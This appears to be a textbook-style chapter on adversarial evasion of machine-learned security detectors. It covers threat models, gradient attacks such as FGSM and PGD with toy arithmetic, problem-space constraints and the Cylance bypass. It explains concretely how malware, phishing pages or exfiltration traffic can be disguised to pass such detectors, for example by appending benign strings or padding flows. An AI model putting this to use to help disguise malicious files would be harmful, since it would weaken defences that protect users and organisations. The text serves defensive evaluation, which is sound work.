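# Detection accuracy and resistance to evasion in security classifiers

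## Security classifiers and how they are evaded

A security classifier, or detector, is a machine-learned model that labels an input malicious or benign. Antivirus products run detectors on files, network monitors on traffic, and mail providers on messages. The same learning methods are used to sort photographs and medical scans, but detectors face an extra difficulty because some of the people who produce their inputs want them to fail. Spammers, for example, rewrite their messages once a filter starts to catch them.

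An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained detector labels it benign. (Corrupting the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.) This section uses three kinds of input as examples. A malware file is a program or document that carries harmful code. A network flow is a summary of one connection between two computers, including its duration, the port used, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way. Spam is unwanted mail. Attackers can change much of an input, but they must keep whatever makes it useful to them. The malware file must still run its exploit, and the spam must still sell something. This requirement limits real attackers more than one would conclude from the mathematics below.

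### One file, from raw bytes to a label

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; the online copy of a 2013 paper) studies detectors for malicious PDFs. A PDF consists of nested objects, such as pages and embedded scripts, and keywords mark each object's type. The detector counts how often each keyword occurs, up to a cap of 100, and ignores everything else. The paper's data contained about 100 keywords. The counts form the feature vector, x, so two PDFs with the same counts get the same label, whatever their scripts do.

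The model then turns x into a single number, the score g(x), and labels the file malicious if the score is at or above a threshold, here zero.

A made-up detector with three keywords shows the arithmetic. It multiplies the count of /JavaScript by 1.5, the count of /Font by −0.4 and the count of /Linearized (a keyword found mainly in legitimate files) by −0.8, adds the products and subtracts 0.5. A file with counts 2, 1 and 0 scores 3.0 − 0.4 − 0 − 0.5 = 2.1, so the detector flags it. A spam filter can do the same with words, and a flow detector with durations and byte counts.

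This toy classifier is a linear model, meaning its score is a sum of the features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Logistic regression, the linear support vector machine (SVM) and the naive Bayes filters of early spam detection are also linear models, and they differ in how they set the weights. A neural network passes the features through layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A shallow network has one of these hidden layers, and a deep network has several. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no tests ("more than three scripts?"). The early experiments also use the kernel SVM, which scores an input by its similarity to stored training examples and is nonlinear but not deep.

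### Four rates from one table

Take a test set of 1,000 files, 200 of them malicious, and a detector A. The counts are invented.

| Files given to detector A | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 malicious files, unaltered | 190 | 10 |
| 800 benign files | 8 | 792 |
| The same 200 malicious files after an attack | 120 | 80 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that A flags, 190 out of 200 or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags, 8 out of 800 or 1%. Clean accuracy is how well A does on files nobody has altered to fool it, measured here as the share of correct labels, (190 + 792) / 1,000 or 98.2%. This figure makes A look better than it is, because a detector that labeled every file benign would still get 80% on this test set, and more on real traffic, where malicious inputs are far rarer.

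The last row gives the robust detection rate, 120 out of 200 or 60%. This figure is meaningful only with a description of the attack and the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. An example of such a description is "at most ten added keywords, by an attacker who knows the weights". A related figure, the attack success rate, is the share of attacked files whose label flips from right to wrong. If the ten files that A already missed stay missed, 70 labels flip. The attack success rate is then 35% if the attacker altered all 200 files and 37% if the attacker altered only the 190 that A caught before the attack, so the two versions are easy to confuse.

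Moving the threshold changes all these rates, so Biggio and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% before plotting how many malicious PDFs the classifier missed. They repeated the measurement as the number of keywords an attacker could add rose from 0 to 50.

### The input gradient

An attacker who can see the model wants to know which features are worth changing. The input gradient supplies this. For each feature, it is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes a little and the others stay put:

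∇g(x) = (∂g/∂x₁, ∂g/∂x₂, …, ∂g/∂x_d)

For a linear model, these rates are the weights. In the toy detector they are 1.5, −0.4 and −0.8 for every file, so adding a /Linearized keyword lowers the score more than any other addition. Adding three takes the score from 2.1 to −0.3, and the file passes.

In a neural network the gradient depends on where the file sits. For one hidden layer of sigmoid units (units that squash their output to between 0 and 1) and a final score squashed in the same way, Biggio and colleagues derive

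∂g/∂xᵢ = g(x)(1 − g(x)) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ(x)(1 − δₖ(x)) vₖᵢ

where vₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to hidden unit k, δₖ(x) is that unit's output, and wₖ is the weight from the unit to the score. The factor in front deserves a second look. If the network is nearly certain that a file is malicious, say g(x) = 0.999, then g(x)(1 − g(x)) is about 0.001 and the whole gradient almost vanishes. The file may be quite easy to disguise all the same.

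Tree ensembles have no useful gradient because their score is flat except where it jumps. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) points to two ways around this. An attacker can use a more complex attack built for trees, or run a gradient attack on a differentiable substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope that the result also evades the tree ensemble.

### One step, then many

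Most attacks in the later literature use the gradient of the loss instead of the score. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the output of a model with parameters θ gets further from the true label y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attack raises it by adjusting x. The best-known version comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who named it the fast gradient sign method:

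x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry but not its size, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the budget limits the largest change to any single feature (the max norm, or ℓ∞) and the loss is nearly linear over that range, no other allowed change raises the loss more. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in each training step. It was not immediately clear why such a crude step works so well on deep networks.

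With ε = 1, the attack changes the toy file's counts from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 1), which lowers the score to −0.6, and the file passes. But the attack has deleted a script, possibly the one that carried the exploit. Biggio and colleagues ruled out deletions because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. With additions only, ε = 1 gives counts of (2, 2, 1) and a score of 0.9, so the file is still flagged and the attacker needs ε = 2. Biggio and colleagues also measured the budget differently, as the total number of added keywords (the Manhattan distance, or ℓ1 norm). Under that measure, the best attack on a linear model keeps adding the keyword whose usable weight is largest in magnitude until its count reaches the cap, instead of changing every feature slightly.

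On a curved model a single long step can miss, because the gradient at x describes the loss only near x. The obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) this is the "basic iterative method": step, clip every pixel back to within ε of the original image, repeat. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as projected gradient descent, the name that stuck:

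xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. "Descent" refers to the negative loss, which the attack decreases by increasing the loss. For PDFs, the allowed set would also exclude any count below the original.

Mądry and colleagues chose this attack because, when they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence comes from small images, where every pixel value can move freely up or down, so the conjecture may not hold for keyword counts that can only go up.

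### From spam filters to deep networks

Spammers were evading filters before researchers had a theory of evasion. By 2004 they were padding messages with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a spammer and a naive Bayes filter. For each word in a message, the filter takes the log of how much likelier the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, and it flags the message if the sum of these logs exceeds a threshold. The spammer looks for the changes that bring the sum down to the threshold with the least effort, and makes them only if getting through is worth that effort. The paper also derives the filter's best response to a spammer who uses this strategy. It makes the strong assumption that each side knows the other's parameters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek)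 drops that assumption and gives efficient algorithms by which an attacker can learn enough about a linear filter to evade it.

These classifiers were all linear, and researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist evasion. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its participants, describes a 2013 test in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own PDF detector, a kernel SVM. The most aggressive strategy they could think of succeeded on 0.025% of malicious files, and they supposed that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack was of a kind suited to linear models, so its failure was very weak evidence that the detector would resist an attack designed for it.

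Biggio and colleagues tested a gradient attack on PDF malware classifiers in a small experiment with 500 malicious and 500 benign files. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past the linear SVM almost every time, and the kernel SVM took somewhat more keywords to evade. A shallow neural network seemed much more robust than either, but this was because the vanishing factor in the formula above made the score so flat for most malicious files that the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the file towards the region where legitimate files lie, the search continued further and evasion of the network rose markedly. The first result had reflected a weakness in the attack, an early case of what people now call gradient masking. Hiding the model didn't help much, since attackers who trained a surrogate on 100 samples labeled by the target did only slightly worse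 than those with full knowledge.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied what deep image classifiers learn. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The changes were nearly invisible, and they often fooled other networks with different layers or training data. The paper called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, treats the 2013 malware work as the earlier demonstration of evasion by optimization, while Biggio and Roli describe the two as parallel discoveries from different premises.

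A year later Goodfellow and colleagues tried their one-step method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25. A deep "maxout" network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. A shallow softmax classifier, which is a linear model for several classes, misclassified 99.9%. The error rate of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. The simple models did slightly worse than the deep one, at least on digits and at this fairly large ε. These results count against the argument that simpler detectors are harder to evade with gradient attacks.

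### Two detectors and a choice

The team that owns detector A could instead use detector B, set to the same 1% false-positive rate. B flags 180 of the 200 unaltered malicious files, and A flags 190. After the same attack with the same budget, B still flags 160, while A flags 120. An ordinary leaderboard would still rank B below A, because B's clean accuracy is 97.2% and A's is 98.2%.

Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance against attack strength for each candidate classifier. They sketch two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross, so a team would choose one based on clean accuracy but the other after simulating attacks. Szegedy and colleagues found a less consistent trade-off when they measured the average pixel change needed to reduce each of their digit classifiers to zero accuracy. A linear model under extreme weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) required a change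 of 0.14 but misread 20% of normal test digits. A network with two hidden layers misread only 1.64% but required a change of just 0.058. A linear model with light weight decay misread 7.4% and required 0.062, so it was much less accurate than the network but only slightly more robust.

Whether A or B catches more malicious files depends on the share p that comes from people who carry out the attack. Out of 200 malicious files, A misses 10 + 70p and B misses 20 + 20p. The two are equal at p = 0.2, and B catches more only when p is higher than that. The team can estimate p from last year's traffic, but those attackers faced the detector in use at the time, and p may well rise once A is in place and people find out how little effort it takes to evade it.

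## Stating what the attacker can change and know

Detector A's robust detection rate of 60% means little without a description of the attack. A threat model, written before testing, describes the attack in full. It states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources those changes require. Two detectors' robust detection rates are comparable only if they were measured under the same threat model.

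*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) reports an experiment in which the attack's success depended on whether the attacker had the detector's current gradients. elShehaby and Matrawy trained three flow detectors (a neural network with two hidden layers, a convolutional network and a linear SVM), retrained them daily on a public dataset, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method and related iterative methods. An attacker with the current day's gradients sharply cut the accuracy of all three, and the SVM's most of all. With gradients one day old, the same attacks left all three above 90%. This is a surprisingly large effect for one day of retraining, but the experiment covers only three days of one dataset. The result also fits poorly with the PDF result of Biggio and colleagues, whose attackers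 did almost as well with a rough surrogate as with full knowledge.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and cost

The official vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal can be to make a system unavailable, to extract private information from it, or to make it produce outputs that suit the attacker, which NIST calls an integrity violation. Evasion is an integrity violation against a model already in use. A threat model for a detector should be more specific and include how often the attacker needs to succeed. Someone who needs one infected attachment in a thousand to get through has a far easier job than someone running a botnet (a network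 of hijacked computers), whose traffic has to pass every day.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the parameters and any defenses. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to query it by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A common gray-box assumption that is important for security is that the attacker knows which features the model uses.

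NIST lists six attacker capabilities. Evasion requires control over the inputs at test time, and many black-box versions also require query access. The other capabilities, such as control over the training data, matter mainly for poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who owns a copy of an antivirus product can easily run that many, but an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the defender's staff, so an outsider may never see the results.

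NIST's scheme has no separate heading for the resources an attacker needs and the drawbacks of evasion, but a threat model should have one. The resources include queries, computing time and skill. The drawbacks include delay, since the defender may retrain the model while the attacker prepares, and any loss of effectiveness from disguising the attack.

### Why a feature vector may match no real file

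*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the real files, packets or messages, from the feature space, which contains the numerical vectors the model takes as input. A feature mapping φ takes an object z to its vector x = φ(z). A feature-space attack only adds a perturbation δ to x. To use the result, the attacker must find a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, and often none exists.

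Suppose a detector reads a flow's packet count, byte count and mean packet size, and a malicious flow has 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 500. A gradient-based attack might change these to 11, 4,900 and 510. But 4,900 bytes in 11 packets have a mean of about 445, so no flow can have these features, and the nearest real one may get quite a different score. Such attacks can also produce impossible categories. Models often store the protocol as a 1 for the protocol in use and a 0 for each of the others, and a sign step with ε = 0.5 can turn "TCP" into half TCP and half UDP.

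elShehaby and Matrawy list more obstacles of this sort. Some protocol numbers are unassigned, a flag that is already 1 cannot go up, and the destination discards any packet whose header gives the wrong length. The reply traffic depends on the machine at the other end.

Changing a program can easily break it. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways for an attacker to disguise Windows malware that still works. The attacker can make drastic changes and run each altered program to check it, which takes time, or change only the parts of the file that don't affect what the program does. Using the second approach, Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers they tested while altering only about 2% of a file's bytes.

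Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- The attacker builds z′ from available transformations, meaning changes that software can make automatically. For malware this might allow adding code but not removing it.
- The changes preserve the semantics, which for malware means that it still does its harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice z′ has to pass a set of tests.
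- The result is plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The disguise survives preprocessing, which covers any step outside the learned model that might undo it, such as stripping out code that never runs.

Meeting these conditions usually alters features that the attacker had no wish to alter. Adding one function call to a program, for example, can mean adding valid parameters and imports as well. If T is the whole sequence of changes, the detector ends up reading

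φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η collects the side effects. They can push the score either way, and the attacker usually can't compute them in advance. A disguise that only just gets under the threshold on paper may therefore fail once somebody builds the file.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful attack in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for one in problem space. If no permitted δ gets a file past the detector, no real version of the file will get past it either, provided the permitted set covers everything the attacker can do. A successful δ does not guarantee a real attack, because there may be no way to build the corresponding file.

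Attackers can still evade some detectors within these constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM that classifies Android apps by their permissions, web addresses and other components. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps and assuming perfect knowledge of the model, they transplanted working code from benign apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes to produce on average.

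### What "imperceptible" means when nobody looks

In image research, a change is imperceptible if a person can't see it, and researchers approximate this by limiting the size of the change to a small ε. Nobody looks at most of the files and flows that a security detector scores, so the attacker instead has to preserve the malicious function and make sure that no other defense, whether a simple rule, a second detector or an analyst, flags the result.

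The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an attacker can use it. Padding a program with a megabyte of text may cause no problems, while changing one byte in the wrong place can stop it from running. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack that only added entries to an Android app's manifest, where the app declares its permissions. The attack strictly limited the number of changes and kept the app working, but a defender could undo the changes by checking for permissions that the app never uses.

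Human perception does matter when a detector passes doubtful cases to analysts. A phishing page must also convince the victim that it is the real page.

### Do attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson, Pierazzi and colleagues from universities and industry argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that research on evasion had drifted away from what attackers do. elShehaby and Matrawy report that the group could not identify a single real attacker who used gradients. One of the group's cases, which Vassilev and colleagues also describe, is a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the group found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, with no sign of optimization. This is suggestive, but a sample of uncertain cases would exclude any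 page disguised well enough for the detector to confidently call it benign.

elShehaby and Matrawy press the point further for network intrusion detection. An outsider can't reach the feature vector, doesn't know which features the detector reads and gets no feedback. An intruder with enough access to query the detector could get by with trial and error, and at that point the defender has bigger problems than machine learning. They reviewed attacks published since 2022, looking for ones that an intruder could plausibly carry out, and found three approaches, each with a catch. Random padding requires no knowledge at all, but it can make the traffic easier to detect. Watching response times and processor load for hints about the detector is unreliable and means staying in the network for a long time. Training a surrogate on captured traffic looks more promising, except that the example they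 examine gives the attacker half of the target's training data.

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason for white-box analysis is to test a system against the worst case. If the strongest possible search finds no evading input within the budget, a weaker search won't find one either. Even skeptics of gradient tests use this argument. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) give their attacker full access to a flow detector's gradients and features. They call this "intentionally generous to the attacker" and reason that a detector that withstands such an attacker should do at least as well in practice.

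That inference is weaker than it looks. Gradient attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the detector's robustness, as the first one did against the shallow network in the PDF experiment, so a failed attack does not bound what an attacker can achieve. Even a valid bound would cover only changes within the tested budget. An attacker who pads a flow with a thousand extra bytes may be far outside a small ε and has no reason to stay within it. The test can also mislead a team choosing between two detectors, because the one that better resists gradient attacks may be easier to fool with padding.

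Attackers who can't see a detector's gradients can still benefit from gradients by attacking a surrogate model and relying on transfer. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded Proofpoint's email protection after training a shadow model of it. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. Gradients make the search faster, but the evading inputs exist either way. Pierazzi and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret.

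The absence of known cases is decent evidence about how attackers, or at least those whom defenders catch, currently behave, but it is weak evidence about how hard a given detector is to evade.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, announced that they had fooled CylancePROTECT, a commercial antimalware product based on machine learning. They had analyzed its engine and found that it relied heavily on text strings and was strongly biased toward files associated with a certain video game. Appending strings from the game to a malicious program was often enough to make the product classify it as benign.

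Sources differ on how often the Cylance bypass worked. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* gives the researchers' own figures, in which the bypass worked for all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, put the reported rate at about 85% and added that Cylance's internal tests had found 50%. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. BlackBerry had already fixed the scoring done in the cloud and promised to update installed copies within days.

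The hard part of this attack was studying the product closely. Once the researchers had done that, even unsophisticated attackers could, in CERT/CC's judgment, disguise any program they had without rewriting it. Vassilev and colleagues count the case as a demonstration by researchers and not as an attack in the wild, so it isn't evidence of what criminals do. It is still relevant to deciding how much a test should let the attacker change. A test that allowed only small changes to each feature could easily have missed this weakness, because the attack worked by adding a lot of material that the model associated with harmless programs.

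### A threat model for a flow detector

Suppose a company wants to know how well its flow detector would catch data theft. Malware on an office computer sends stolen files to a server the attacker runs. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the threat model | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get the theft flows labeled benign. Flooding the company with false alarms is out of scope. |
| Knowledge, likely attacker | Common flow features and traffic recorded on the infected computer. No weights, scores or alerts. |
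| Knowledge, worst case | All features, the current weights and the threshold. |
| Available changes | Delays, extra packets and padding, in both directions. |
| Preserved function | The stolen files arrive complete, in valid network traffic. |
| Plausibility and other checks | Firewall rules and a daily volume alarm stay on, and an analyst reviews whatever they flag. |
| Budget | At most 50% more bytes and twice the transfer time. |
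| Cost, likely attacker | No queries and two days of preparation, during which the company retrains the detector. |
| Figure to report | Robust detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, separately for each attacker. |

The attacker here runs the server and can pad traffic in both directions, including the replies. A test that froze the reply features would therefore make the detector look safer than it is. elShehaby and Matrawy treat reply traffic as outside the attacker's control, which is correct for an attack on somebody else's server.

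The two attackers have the same budget and differ only in knowledge and cost. If the detector catches 85% of the likely attacker's flows and 30% of the worst-case attacker's, the company can see how much of its protection depends on keeping the model private, which it couldn't see from an average of the two rates.

Ideally, testers alter recorded packets and then extract the features again, so that the packet count, byte count and mean size agree. This takes more work than adding numbers to a feature vector, so some experiments instead use a feature-space attack that is allowed to change only certain features. Designers can also favor features that are hard to change.

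## Why small changes get past a deep detector

The fast gradient sign method works so well on deep networks partly because small changes to many terms in a weighted sum can add up to a large change in the total. This is true of any weighted sum with many terms, so it doesn't depend on the network's depth.

### Small shifts add up

Take a linear score g(x) = w·x + b with d features, each of which the attacker may change by at most ε. A change δ moves the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Each term can fall by at most ε|wᵢ|, which happens when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ), so the largest possible drop is

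ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

In the three-keyword detector the absolute weights add up to 2.7, which is why ε = 1 took the score from 2.1 to −0.6.

Suppose the weights on the d features are all the same size and the weight vector has Euclidean length 1. Each weight then has size 1/√d, their absolute values add up to √d, and the score drops by ε√d. At ε = 0.1, the drop is about 0.55 for 30 features and 3.2 for 1,000. If each feature instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.1, however many features there are. A detector can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be easy to evade.

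A drop of 3.2 is enough only if the file's score started less than 3.2 above the threshold. If all 1,000 features provided equally good evidence of malice, the scores of malicious files would also grow with √d, and the extra features would not help the attacker. They help when they carry weight in the score but provide little additional evidence of malice.

Goodfellow and colleagues made the same argument in 2014 but concluded that the drop grows in proportion to d, which is right only if the average weight stays the same size as features are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that a network's typical weights shrink as the number of inputs grows, so the drop grows only in proportion to √d.

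### The dual norm

For a model that isn't linear, the gradient takes the place of the weights. Over a short distance the loss changes by roughly ∇ₓL · δ. If the budget is ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, Hölder's inequality caps this product at ε‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some allowed δ always reaches the cap. So

largest increase in loss ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖_q

The norm on the right is the dual of the norm that measures the budget. The same rule gives the largest drop in a score, and for the toy detector it is exact:

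| What the budget limits | Dual norm | Best use of the budget | Drop in the toy score at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature (ℓ∞) | Sum of absolute gradient entries (ℓ1) | Move every feature by ε | 2.7 |
| Euclidean length of the change (ℓ2) | Euclidean length of the gradient (ℓ2) | Move straight along the gradient | 1.75 |
| Total change over all features (ℓ1) | Largest absolute gradient entry (ℓ∞) | Spend everything on one feature | 1.5 |

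The attacker in the first row does the most damage partly because ε = 1 allows a total change of 3 in that case. Robust detection rates at the same ε are therefore not comparable across norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the max-norm budget by d^(1/p) to get a comparable budget in another norm.

The formula assumes that features can increase or decrease. If the attacker can only add keywords, the first row gives 1.2 and the last gives 0.8.

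### How linear is a deep network?

The formula is useful only if the gradient stays fairly steady over the distance ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks meet this condition because people design them to be easy to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged, so it is made of two straight pieces. When they moved an image of a digit steadily along the sign direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label held over a wide range of ε. This was evidence against the earlier suspicion that adversarial examples came from extreme nonlinearity.

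The linear account in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also helps explain why attacks transfer, since models that all behave roughly like the same linear classifier should make similar mistakes. The paper tests this with digits altered to fool a maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, got a digit wrong, it chose the same label as the maxout network 54.3% of the time.

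Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm finds every boundary between regions along a line connecting two inputs. Between an image and its fast-gradient-sign version, they found many boundaries, packed more densely than in a random direction. The slopes on either side of a boundary could still have been similar, but the gradients along the line differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces, which fits poorly with the view that ordinary networks are too linear.

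This refutes the strict version of the claim, but a weaker version holds. A gradient can change a great deal and still point in broadly the same direction, and as long as it does, a step raises the loss. The size of the allowed change also matters. For changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a trained network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 25% in their digit experiments, and over that distance the gradient at the starting point is a much rougher guide.

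This doesn't make linear models safer. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that separates the classes and stays flat around every training example, which a linear model can't do. However, ordinary training does not optimize for this flatness.

### More inputs, larger gradients

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth carries over from one weighted sum to a whole ReLU network, at least before training. Standard initialization draws each weight at random with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, which keeps signals from growing or shrinking sharply as they pass through the layers. Each entry of the input gradient then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d, so the sum of the d entries' absolute values is proportional to √d.

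This result does not depend on the layout of the network. A unit with more inputs gives the attacker more paths to the output, but its initial weights are just enough smaller to compensate. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. It predicts about the same gradient for two layers as for twenty, so it can explain why a detector with many inputs is easy to evade, but not why a deep detector would be easier to evade than a shallow one.

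Researchers tested whether the effect survives training using CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. They enlarged the pictures from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The largest pictures had 64 times as many inputs as the originals, for which the theory predicts an eightfold increase in the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The measured gradients grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability rose with them, while accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. Copied pixels carry no new information, so the added vulnerability must come from the classifiers rather than the pictures. Penalizing large gradients during training weakened the growth, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the growth nearly disappeared.

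In these experiments the attacker could change every pixel. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead varies how many dimensions the attacker can move in, which is closer to the situation of someone disguising a file. In the equal-weight linear model, an attacker who controls k of the d features can lower the score by εk/√d. With ε = 0.1, controlling 50 of 1,000 features lowers the score by 0.16, compared with 3.2 for controlling all of them. A team comparing detectors should therefore consider how many inputs an attacker can change and how much weight the model puts on them, as well as the total number of inputs.

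### What depth can add

Define a layer's gain as the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. If layer i has gain Kᵢ, a change of length ‖δ‖ at the input of an L-layer network can cause a change of at most

K₁ · K₂ · … · K_L · ‖δ‖

at the output. Five layers with a gain of 2 allow up to 2⁵ = 32-fold amplification, so a change of length 0.1 could grow to 3.2.

The product of the layers' gains is an upper bound, and a trained network may fall far short of it. A network reaches the bound only if each layer stretches most in exactly the direction in which the previous layer's output moved. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Both have a gain of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every change at its original size. ReLU units can also switch off and block a change altogether. Depth therefore makes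 amplification possible, but we have to measure a trained intrusion detector to know whether it occurs.

In one toy experiment, a deep network became far more fragile than its task required. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, generated images that were either all black (−1) or all white (+1), added a little noise to the pixels and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker moves every pixel by up to 0.9. But after an 18-layer network was trained on 10,000 such images until it fit 99.9% of the labels, changing the pixels by 0.01 flipped its prediction on nearly every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

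Nakkiran argues that fitting wrong labels forces the network to change its output sharply between nearly identical images, which requires a high gain. The cause is overfitting more than depth itself, but a linear model has much less capacity to memorize bad labels. A deep malware detector trained to near-perfect accuracy on data with some mislabeled files could plausibly develop the same weakness.

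### Predictive but fragile features

So far the vulnerability has looked like a defect in the model. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate much of it in the training data. They use "feature" more broadly than a keyword count, to mean any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

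E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some of this correlation survives the worst change in the allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. Suppose a feature takes the values +1 and −1 and matches the label on 90% of files. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can set it at will, its worst-case usefulness is −1, because the attacker can make it mismatch the label on every file. A model trained only for accuracy will still rely on it, because its loss doesn't penalize fragility. The /Linearized keyword in the toy PDF detector is one such feature, and the video-game strings in the Cylance case were roughly the same kind.

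Ilyas and colleagues supported this with two experiments on images. In the first, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images became fairly robust. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

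In a second experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an existing network took it for another class, then labeled it as that class. The labels look wrong to a person, but a new network trained on this dataset still did well on normal test images. This suggests that the tiny alterations contained real information about the classes. It would also explain why alterations that fool one model often fool others, because models trained on similar data would learn the same fragile features.

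Several later papers dispute how much these results show. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argues that some of the second result comes from faint traces of robust features in the alterations, enough to account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. Nakkiran built attacks designed to fool one network but not others trained for the same task. They succeeded 98.6% of the time on their target and 0.8% of the time on a new network, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for projected gradient descent, a standard attack. When he repeated the mislabeling experiment, training on the standard attacks gave 23.7% accuracy on normal test images, where guessing would give 10%. Training on his attacks gave 2.5%, which suggests that his altered images fooled the target without containing features useful for classifying normal images.

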